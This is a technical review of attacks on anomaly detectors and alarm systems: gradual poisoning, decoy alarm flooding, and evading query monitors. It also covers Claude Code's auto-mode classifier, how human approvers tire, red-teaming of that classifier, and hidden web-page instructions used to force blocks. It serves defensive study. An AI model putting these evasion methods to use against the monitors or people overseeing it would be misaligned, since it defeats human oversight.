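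### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

These results assume that every new input comes from the attacker. Usually some come from honest users, and they pull the centre back. Suppose a fraction $\nu$ of inputs comes from the attacker, and honest inputs average out at the original centre. An attack point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$, while an honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected change per input is therefore

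$$\frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{(1-\nu)\,D}{n}$$

which reaches zero at $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$. Starting from zero, the expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. The ceiling is about 0.05 radii for an attacker who supplies 5% of the data, 0.25 for 20% and 1 for 50%. A harmful input further outside the boundary than this stays out of reach, apart from random fluctuations, which shrink as the window grows. (The paper prints the condition for failure with the inequality the wrong way round.)

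The ceiling doesn't depend on the window size. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\nu = 5\%$, the centre covers 95% of the distance to the ceiling after about 3,150 inputs. With a window ten times larger, the centre gets equally far but takes about ten times as many inputs. Slower learning therefore delays the damage, and limiting the attacker's share of the data limits how large the damage can get.

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every honest input. As the centre moves, some honest inputs on the far side fall outside the boundary, and the detector no longer learns from them. They stop pulling the centre back, which effectively increases the attacker's share. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a fraction $\alpha$ of honest inputs, it returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning for a while. Provided that honest data are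 symmetrical along the direction of the attack, the ceiling becomes

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For $\nu = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5\%$ this is 0.058, slightly above the 0.053 without rejections. So with the safeguard, the attacker can't exceed the limit by causing honest data to be rejected, but the limit itself is no lower.

### A test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on 2,950 requests to a research institute's web server and on 20 known exploits. The detector counted how often each three-byte sequence occurred in a request, and its radius gave a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

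An attacker with full control of the data needed few points, even against the nearest-point rule. The detector started with 250 training points, and the attacker never needed more than 35% of that number to get an exploit accepted. Few points were enough because the exploits were close to normal traffic. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training points, the exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary.

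Kloft and Laskov used these distances to calculate the share of traffic an attacker would have to supply, which ranged from 5.5% for the easiest exploit to 15.2% for the hardest. They then simulated an attack with the hardest exploit. It failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the theory was quite accurate for this exploit. For the second safeguard, they suggest halting learning at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, which is high enough to avoid needless interruptions. An operator could estimate the rate by holding back new data for a period such as a day before the detector learns from them.

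Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying this much traffic on a busy site would take a lot of resources. That seems right, but on a quiet site 15% may be only a few hundred requests. The administrator's account is even more vulnerable, because an intruder who uses it every day that the administrator doesn't may supply a large part of the data for its profile. The risk depends on the attacker's share of the data used to train the particular model under attack.

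### The Boiling Frog attack

An attacker can also distort a detector's model of normal variation. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The detector measures the traffic on 54 links every five minutes and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the traffic varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions describe most of the normal variation. The detector raises an alarm when too much of a measurement lies outside these four directions.

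The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route. During the week before, they send varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. PCA's directions are fitted to variation in the traffic, so they turn towards that route. A flood at right angles to all of these directions counts entirely as abnormal, but only half of it does if the angle shrinks to 30 degrees.

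Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that increased traffic on the route by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The attacker only had to know the current traffic on the link where they added the chaff, so they could add more when traffic was heavy.

In the Boiling Frog version of the attack, the attacker starts with little chaff and adds more each week. The detector retrains weekly and leaves out anything it has flagged, but each new model tolerates a little more chaff than the last. Increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the flood a 50% chance of passing undetected. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that the attacker needs much less chaff this way but has to wait moderately longer.

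*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a more robust detector. Ordinary PCA measures variation by the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. The new detector instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median absolute deviation is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.6. If 100 replaces the 5, the standard deviation rises to 44, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. The detector also sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values.

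In one example with 35% poisoning, ordinary PCA's main direction turned sharply towards the target route, while the robust detector's moved noticeably less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that moderate amounts of chaff brought ordinary PCA close to random guessing. On nearly all routes, the robust detector kept a much better balance between missed floods and false alarms, and it lost very little performance when there was no poisoning. However, a median resists extreme values only while they are a minority. It also moves if the attacker shapes most of the data or shifts them by amounts too small to stand out.

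They ran the multi-week attacks on artificial traffic with no long-term trend, because real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that PCA didn't work consistently from one week to the next. They argue that the attacks' success on data this easy for PCA is strong evidence against it. But they didn't test these attacks in the changing conditions that make retraining necessary.

### Poisoning industrial detectors

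Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, were more optimistic about detectors in industrial plants. They used an autoencoder, which scores sensor readings by reconstruction error, and data from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The attacker controls one sensor and might, for example, report a low water level in a full tank so that the plant overfills it. The detector receives the same false readings as the plant's controller.

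The attacker prepares by falsifying the readings slightly, waiting for the detector to retrain, and then falsifying them more. Kravchik and Shabtai used two algorithms to generate these readings. One moves halfway towards the final false reading, or less if a half step would raise an alarm. The other traces the training process backwards to calculate which readings would shift the detector most.

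Neither algorithm could hide any of the ten recorded attacks at full strength. When Kravchik and Shabtai scaled the attacks down, four got past the detector, and one of those needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold stopped that one, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. It makes sense that the sensors helped, because a false water level then has to agree with the flow into the tank, and the attacker doesn't control the flow meter.

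The follow-up by Kravchik and colleagues was much less reassuring. They simulated seven of the attacks by altering normal recordings, because recordings of the real attacks didn't show the true readings. The detector analysed between 2 and 30 consecutive readings at a time. At every length, at least one of the two algorithms succeeded on six of the seven attacks, and at the shortest length on all seven. Some attacks needed only one poisoned sample, and the hardest needed 39. Two attacks succeeded even though the detector modelled the same four sensors that had stopped the poisoning in 2020.

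The two studies aren't directly comparable, because most of the 2020 attacks pushed a reading far above anything in the training data, while the later ones changed it by at most the width of the normal range. The later study also changed the details of training. But its results suggest that the earlier poisoning attempts failed more because of the particular tests than because autoencoders generally resist poisoning.

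Both studies assumed an attacker who knows the detector completely. Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time, their algorithms could make the detector accept almost any attack on artificial signals. They expect normal changes in a real plant's process to make earlier poisoning ineffective, and an operator may notice a long attack. The plant's controller also reacts to false readings, and recorded data doesn't include that reaction.

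### Following real change and resisting induced change

The defender wants a detector that adapts to real changes but not to changes an attacker induces. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that a learner can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. Kloft and Laskov's model can be used to calculate how much this harms the defender.

Suppose honest data drift by $v$ radii per input. The centre closes $1/n$ of the gap with every input, so it settles $vn$ radii behind the data. This lag has to stay below one radius, or the detector will reject typical honest inputs and stop learning from them. So $n$ must be smaller than $1/v$. But an attacker who supplies all the data can move the centre by $1/n$ radii per input, which is more than $v$. Such an attacker can therefore move any detector of this kind faster than the honest drift it is able to follow.

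The table shows this for a drift of one radius per 10,000 inputs.

| Window | Lag behind honest data | Inputs an attacker needs to move the centre by 2 radii |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 radii | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 radii | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | too large to keep up | 40,000 |

Halting learning when false alarms rise has the same problem, because real change also causes false alarms. The detector may then stop learning just when it most needs to. An attacker might even cause false alarms on purpose to stop the learning. A steady false alarm rate also doesn't show that the detector still works. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, false alarms stayed rare while detection collapsed.

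Limiting the attacker's share of the data involves less of a conflict, because the detector can use a short window to follow real change quickly and the attacker can still push the centre only about $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii away from where the honest data now lie. However, the limit is hard to enforce. A service could cap how much its detector learns from any one account, but an attacker may control many accounts. A profile of a single user or sensor has no other source of data to dilute the attacker's.

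In those cases the defender needs information that the attacker can't influence. A plant can keep a fixed upper limit on the water level that retraining doesn't change. For the administrator's account, the employer could compare each week with a baseline from six months ago as well as with the previous week. The intruder's 276 lookups a day would then stand out, but so would the lookups of an administrator who had taken over a colleague's customers. Someone who knows about the change of duties would have to tell the two apart.

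## False-alarm flooding and alert fatigue

The person who decides whether an alarm indicates a theft or just a change of duties can examine only so many alarms a day. Because attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even if nobody interferes. People who see one false alarm after another may also check each one less carefully. An attacker can make both problems worse by setting off alarms on purpose.

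### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 10 of them attacks, and a detector flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument with Bayes' theorem. If a share $\pi$ of events are attacks, and the detector flags a share $d$ of attacks and a share $f$ of harmless events, then

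$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The base-rate fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how small $\pi$ is.

| Attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
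| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Catching the last 10% of attacks adds one true alarm a day, while flagging a tenth as many harmless events removes 900 false ones. (The phrase "false alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless events that a detector flags or the share of its alarms that are false. In the first row, these are 0.1% and 99%.)

Axelsson's example has 100,000 events and two attacks a day. If a detector caught 70% of attacks and flagged one harmless event in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms would be true. If it flagged one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true, even if it caught every attack. The anomaly detectors whose tests he reviewed flagged at least one harmless event in 10,000. He acknowledged that someone using a stolen account may cause many unusual events, which gives a detector more than one chance to catch them.

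In the million-event example, staff who can check 500 randomly chosen alarms a day will see, on average, about 4.5 of the 9 true ones. If an attacker adds 9,000 decoy alarms, they will see about 0.45. The detector still flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of ordinary harmless events, so its AUROC on test data does not reflect the drop.

### Deliberate flooding

Tools for producing decoys existed by 2001. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) studied Snort, which compares network packets with the signatures of known attacks. They built but did not release a tool that could set off nearly all of Snort's alarms. Another tool of the time, Stick, could set off 450 alarms in two seconds, or 9,000 in 40 seconds at that rate.

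These tools worked because Snort judged each packet separately, without checking whether it belonged to a real connection. Patton and colleagues proposed adding that check. They expected anomaly detectors to be vulnerable too but didn't test any. Decoys may be easier to make for a novelty detector, since they don't have to resemble an attack.

Patton and colleagues also describe a less conspicuous method than flooding, in which an attacker repeats some harmless activity until the administrator tells the detector to ignore it, then uses the same activity in a real attack. This resembles poisoning a detector that keeps learning, except that the administrator, rather than the detector, learns to treat the activity as harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions written to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

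Forged intrusions can also make an automatic defence block legitimate machines, as in the example from Barreno and colleagues. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) demonstrated a similar attack on systems that automatically generate filters to stop new computer worms. The attack makes these systems generate filters that cause a denial of service.

In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, Huang and Zhu (2021) gave the name IDoS to attacks that exhaust an operator's attention with superfluous alarms, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack exhausts a computer with superfluous requests. For example, an attacker might keep trying wrong passwords on a database to distract the operator while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor.

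In their model, each new alarm interrupts the check in progress, so it can help to hide some alarms. Suppose alarms arrive at random at an average rate $\beta$, a sound decision takes time $\tau$, and the operator sees only every $m$-th alarm. The probability of finishing a check before the next visible alarm is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{m-1} \frac{(\beta\tau)^n e^{-\beta\tau}}{n!}$$

With one alarm a minute on average and three minutes per decision, this gives:

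| Alarms shown | Checks that the operator finishes | Share of all alarms properly checked |
|---|---|---|
| all | 5% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 3 | 42% | 14.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 16.3% |
| 1 in 8 | 99% | 12.4% |

The operator does best here by ignoring four alarms out of five. If a flood makes alarms ten times as frequent, an operator who sees them all will finish almost no checks. Showing only one alarm in 40 lets the operator finish about 14 checks an hour, compared with about 10 before the flood. But those 14 come from 600 alarms, most of them decoys, so hiding alarms protects the operator from interruptions without reducing the dilution of real alarms by decoys.

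The model overstates interruptions, since a real operator can finish one check before looking at the next alarm. A later version, *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), learns which categories of alarm to make less noticeable. It reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20%, but only in simulations with a simulated operator. The most destructive floods in these simulations also took too many resources to be worthwhile for the attacker. That result depends on the resources needed to make each decoy, and a tool like Stick needed almost none.

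### What people do with unreliable alarms

When Axelsson wrote, no experiments had tested how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on research in power stations and factories suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device if half its alarms are false. He also cited advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Twenty years later, *Cry Wolf* (2020) still found few quantitative experiments in computer security, even though often more than 95% of an intrusion detector's alarms are false.

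For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alarms overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate.

The interviews suggest that most of these alarms are what one analyst called benign triggers, in which the detector correctly finds the pattern it was built to detect, but the cause is legitimate. One customer sold a type of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Another team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new tool without telling them.

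A novelty detector would be right to flag that traffic, since it was new. Measuring novelty more accurately therefore wouldn't remove such alarms, but a record of planned changes could. The distinction may also help explain an earlier interview study's finding that analysts don't regard false alarms as a major problem, which Alahmadi and colleagues set out to examine. Their survey and interviews were both small, and 14 of the 21 interviewees worked in Britain.

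Attentive analysts can judge alarms fairly well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right in 83% of cases, though they rarely gave a correct justification. This result doesn't show how accurate they would be after hundreds of alarms in a day.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) compared a group whose alarms were 50% false with a group whose alarms were 86% false. Their measures included sensitivity, the share of true alarms that people recognise, and precision, the share of the alarms they confirm that are true. Sensitivity is the better sign of fatigue, because precision falls as the share of false alarms rises, even if people stay equally careful. Someone who recognises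 80% of true alarms and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group but only 39% in the second.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger study of sensitivity, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, or it can use "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

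People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. If careless testers tended to answer more prompts, they would be overrepresented late in sessions, which could explain part of the decline.

Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failures, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Many may already have had the habit of clicking "approve". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research in which people habitually accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own.

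The study is only indirect evidence about novelty detectors. It used permission prompts, most of them for routine commands, and no attacker was trying to wear the testers down. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

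Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that software that learns from its users' decisions shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

Some users switch off the permission prompts, as Kloft and Laskov expected operators to do with a noisy detector. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effects clear.

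People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who judged every action separately blocked about 60% of these unwanted actions. Unlike in Anthropic's test, unwanted actions were common, the session was short, and the prompts described the actions in plain language. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

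A second group in Yan's experiment first wrote general rules, such as "never" or "ask" for spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most of the rules said "ask", and participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, so fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers.

### Using limited attention well

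Grouping merges similar alarms, so 9,000 identical decoys from one address become a single entry. This works against crude floods, but an attacker can vary the addresses and patterns. An attacker can also make the real attack resemble the decoys, so that it is merged into their group and hidden.

A rate limit caps how many alarms from one source reach the staff. An attacker who controls many accounts or forges addresses can get around it, just as they can get around a limit on how much a detector learns from one account. If the cap keeps only the first few alarms from each source, an attacker can also use up the allowance with decoys before the real attack. Keeping a random sample of each source's alarms avoids this second problem.

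Random checking is also safer than a predictable order. If staff check the oldest alarms first, an attacker can use up the whole day's capacity by sending 500 decoys just after midnight. If they check the most severe alarms first, 500 severe-looking decoys have the same effect. With random checking, each true alarm still has a 5% chance of being checked even if the attacker sends 9,000 decoys.

Staff can do better than giving every alarm an equal chance of being checked by considering the attacker's choices. Huang and Zhu's survey of ways to rank alarms includes methods based on game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others will do. Suppose a successful attack does 100 units of damage to a customer database or 20 to a test server. Each target produces 500 alarms a day, staff can check 500 in total, and a check always stops an attack.

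| Database alarms checked | Server alarms checked | Expected damage, database attack | Expected damage, server attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 20 |
| 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7 | 16.7 |

An attacker who knows the policy will choose the more damaging target, so the last row is best for the defender. But decoys still work. If the attacker adds 4,500 of them to the database alarms, staff can check at most 10% of those alarms, and a database attack does at least 90 units of expected damage.

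Staff can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. A second alarm can help a lot. In the million-event example, one alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 900 ($0.9/0.001$). If one source in 100,000 is hostile, a single alarm about a source raises the probability that it is hostile to only about 0.9%, while two independent alarms raise it to 89%. But real alarms are seldom independent, since one harmless change can set off several. Waiting also gives an intruder more time, and an attacker who can forge addresses can use a flood to trigger repeated alarms about innocent sources.

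### A second detector to sort the alarms

Automated triage uses another program to filter alarms before people see them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions and reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions.

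In the network example, a second stage with the same effect would keep about 4.7% of the false alarms and 89% of the true ones. The last column assumes that staff can still check 500 alarms a day.

| Situation | Alarms left for staff | True alarms that staff see |
|---|---|---|
| No triage, no decoys | 1,009 | 4.5 |
| No triage, 9,000 decoys | 10,009 | 0.45 |
| Triage, no decoys | 55 | 8 |
| Triage, 9,000 ordinary decoys | 479 | 8 |
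| Triage, 9,000 decoys designed to pass it | 9,055 | 0.44 |

Triage nearly doubles the number of true alarms that staff see on a normal day, and it fully protects against a flood of ordinary decoys. But it gives no protection if every decoy passes the second stage, so a realistic test has to include an attacker who designs decoys to pass that stage.

Anthropic tried something similar for harmful actions, though not for floods of false alarms. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo attacked again with examples that Anthropic hadn't seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

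### When a gate can't keep up

A safety gate needs a rule for flagged inputs that nobody has time to check. It can block them, which an attacker may exploit to deny service, or let them through, which an attacker may exploit to get past it. The table shows both rules for the network example, with 500 random checks a day and no triage.

| Rule for unchecked alarms | Without decoys | With 9,000 decoys |
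|---|---|---|
| Block them | 504 harmless events blocked | 950 harmless events blocked |
| Let them through | 4.5 flagged attacks succeed | 8.6 flagged attacks succeed |

Blocking disrupts little here, because even during the flood it stops only about 0.1% of harmless events. It disrupts far more if the gate blocks everything from a suspicious sender or stops the whole system after too many alarms. An attacker who can alter other people's inputs can also lower the familiarity scores of those inputs, so that the gate blocks many more of them.

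Blocking every event that raises an alarm, without checking any of them, stops 9 attacks but also blocks 1,000 harmless events. This is worthwhile if an attack does more than about 111 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless event. A flood of decoys doesn't change this threshold, because blocking a decoy harms nobody. But it cuts the share of alarms that are true from 0.9% to 0.09%, and an operator who looks only at that share may stop blocking when it is most needed.

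Many organisations choose to let flagged inputs through. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security centres avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt business, because they don't trust their detectors enough. The researchers describe what happened at the American retailer Target in 2013, when a detector raised an alarm about malware that intruders had installed to steal customers' card data. Target's staff had turned off the detector's automatic deletion of such files, so the response depended on people. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

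The detector can also run out of capacity before any person does. SecurityWeek describes research on Suricata, an open-source network detector, in which some rules took so long to analyse certain traffic that the system began to drop traffic. This can cause a denial of service or let an attack go undetected.

Claude Code's auto mode combines the two approaches. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user to approve actions by hand. If no user is present, the session ends. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 blocks would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions, so false alarms alone should seldom reach that limit in one session.

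An attacker who can cause repeated blocks, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, could use this rule to end an unattended session. If a user is present, the same blocks would transfer the decision to the user from the classifier, which stopped 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. A user who has just seen several blocked actions may well be more alert than the testers were, but the test didn't cover that situation.

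## Whether an attackable detector still adds safety among other defences

A detector that a capable attacker can evade may still be worth keeping. The case for it has four premises:

1. Many dangerous inputs don't come from an attacker.
2. Evading the detector costs an attacker something.
3. The other safeguards fail on different inputs.
4. The detector does little harm of its own.

The detector can still add safety when some of these conditions fail. If evading it takes no effort, it gives no protection against attackers but can still catch accidents. But if the other safeguards already catch everything the detector catches, it adds nothing, no matter how accurate it is.

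### Dangerous inputs that nobody designed

Suppose a factory's control system receives 100 dangerous inputs a year from faults and unusual conditions, and 5 from attackers. A detector that catches 80% of the accidental inputs and none of the attacks stops 80 of the 105. But if each accidental input does one unit of damage and each attack does 50, attacks account for 250 of the 350 units, and the detector prevents only 23% of the damage. In a survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, more practitioners named out-of-distribution data as a main problem than named adversarial attacks. This suggests that accidental novelty is common, but it doesn't show how much of the damage accidental novelty causes.

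Accidents don't adapt to a detector, so one that catches 80% of foggy scenes this winter will probably catch about 80% next winter. But that rate has to be measured on the kind of accident the detector will face. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards. One safeguard, a filter of 174 text patterns, missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that its developers had used to improve it, but 53% in a collection about cloud computing, which the patterns weren't written for. The filter isn't a novelty detector, but the accuracy of novelty detectors also varies greatly with the kind of novel input.

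### The damage an undetected attacker can do

If an attacker always evades the detector, its detection rate is zero at every threshold. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes measuring how much damage an attacker can do per unit of time without raising an alarm, and comparing this with the average time between false alarms. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the detector completely and redesigns the attack whenever the operator changes the threshold.

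Their detectors use a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading. The residual $r_k$ is the absolute difference between the prediction and the $k$-th reading. The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single residual reaches a threshold. A cumulative-sum detector adds up the residuals, but subtracts an allowance $\delta$ from each one for ordinary noise:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + r_k - \delta)$$

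It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Replacing a negative sum with zero can only raise it, so after $N$ readings

$$S_N \geq \sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k - N\delta$$

If there has been no alarm, $S_N$ is at most $\tau$, and therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k \leq \tau + N\delta$$

Suppose an attacker makes the water in a filling tank seem to rise more slowly than it does. Each false reading adds its residual to the gap between the real and reported levels, and after $N$ readings this gap can be at most $\tau + N\delta$ without being detected. The attacker can reach this limit with a first residual of $\tau + \delta$ and a residual of $\delta$ in every later reading.

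The table compares two detectors, using invented settings and one reading per second. The cumulative-sum detector has a $\tau$ of 5 mm and a $\delta$ of 0.1 mm, and the other raises an alarm when a single residual reaches 1 mm.

| Length of attack | Largest hidden deviation, cumulative sum | Largest hidden deviation, single readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.1 mm | 1 mm |
| 1 minute | 11 mm | 60 mm |
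| 10 minutes | 65 mm | 600 mm |
| 1 hour | 365 mm | 3,600 mm |

If the tank overflows at a hidden deviation of 300 mm, the attacker needs about 5 minutes to overflow it without triggering the single-reading detector and 49 minutes to do so without triggering the cumulative-sum detector. For the first few seconds, though, the cumulative-sum detector allows a larger deviation than the single-reading detector.

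The operator has to set $\delta$ larger than the average residual in normal operation, or the sum will climb to the threshold without any attack. A more accurate model of the plant allows a smaller $\delta$, which limits the damage an attack can do.

Urbina and colleagues tested attack detection on a room-sized water treatment plant, where too much acid can damage the filters. In their first tests, a cumulative-sum detector with a simple linear model caught every attack on the water's acidity. They then designed attacks to stay below the detector's threshold. With a larger linear model, such an attack could make the water dangerously acidic in under three minutes. With the most detailed nonlinear model, it took more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely.

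They ran undetected attacks on a water tank, lasting 40 minutes on average. The single-reading detector prevented an overflow only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. The cumulative-sum detector prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, an estimate based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. At that rate, a site with 100 such tanks would get about 850 false alarms a day, far too many for most operators to investigate properly.

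The bound also assumes that the attacker raises no alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) describes work with a looser definition, in which an attack counts as hidden if it barely changes the alarm rate. If operators dismiss occasional alarms as false, the attacker can falsify one reading by any amount, because no one will act on the alarm it triggers.

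### When a small deviation does little harm

A detector that limits the hidden deviation also limits the harm if the harm grows with the deviation and something ends the attack in time. If a worker checks a mechanical gauge on the invented tank every 30 minutes, the hidden deviation never exceeds 185 mm, which is well short of an overflow. Similarly, *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS* reports that, with appropriate thresholds, undetected attacks could not raise the pressure in a tank to 3,000 kPa.

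The same calculation works for the administrator who looks up 20 customer records a day. With an allowance of 4 extra lookups a day and a threshold of 50, an intruder can look up at most 1,050 extra records in 250 working days without triggering an alarm. The detector has to compare each day with a fixed baseline of 20, because an intruder could gradually raise a baseline that the detector kept relearning. The limit protects most of a database of 10,000 customers, but an intruder can still get any particular customer's record with one lookup.

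A single undetected step is enough to cause serious harm when even a small action is harmful, such as deleting the only copy of a file or adding a hidden administrator account, which the Linux detector pH could not prevent.

Even a temporary deviation can do lasting damage. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attacker who manipulates the equipment that keeps a power grid at 60 Hz. A controller that reacts to accumulated error eventually brought the frequency back to normal, but a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators. No limit applies to an attacker who controls all the sensors and all the equipment, because they can report exactly the readings that the model predicts and keep the residuals at zero whatever happens in the plant.

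### Making evasion more expensive

The effort needed to evade a detector deters attackers more if they have to repeat it for every attack. An evasion method that takes 100 hours to develop requires only six minutes of work per target if it works on 1,000 targets. Defenders can try to make evasion harder by keeping the detector secret, making it partly random, or limiting and monitoring queries.

Secrecy works best for things the defender can easily change, such as a threshold. An attacker without access to the detector can often train a substitute, although the attack may then need larger changes to the input.

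Randomisation makes it harder to prepare an input that is sure to pass. Suppose a service picks one of five detectors at random for each submission, and an input evades only one of them. It passes 20% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of getting it through at least once. The service therefore has to limit retries or use the same detector whenever it sees the same input. An attacker can also optimise against the average of all five detectors, as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat the detector based on dropout.

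A query limit slows attackers who have to learn about the detector from its outputs. At 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 25,000 queries takes 250 days from one account but six hours from 1,000 accounts.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed detecting the attacker's search for an adversarial input. An attacker who estimates gradients submits many nearly identical inputs, so a monitor that stores past queries can flag a new one that is too similar to them. They also introduced query blinding, a countermeasure in which the attacker makes each query look different, for example by rotating it slightly. Later monitors withstood this fairly well. One of them, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker.

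In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke Blacklight and three other monitors. Their main insight was that an attacker can learn from a monitor's rejections how different queries must be from one another, then search with queries just different enough to avoid rejection. The table shows the success rates of some attacks on image classifiers protected by Blacklight. NES and Square, unlike HopSkipJump, use class probabilities.

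| Images | Attack | Ordinary version | With query blinding | Adapted to the monitor | Average queries, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 0% | 33% | 93% | 218 |
| ImageNet | NES | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
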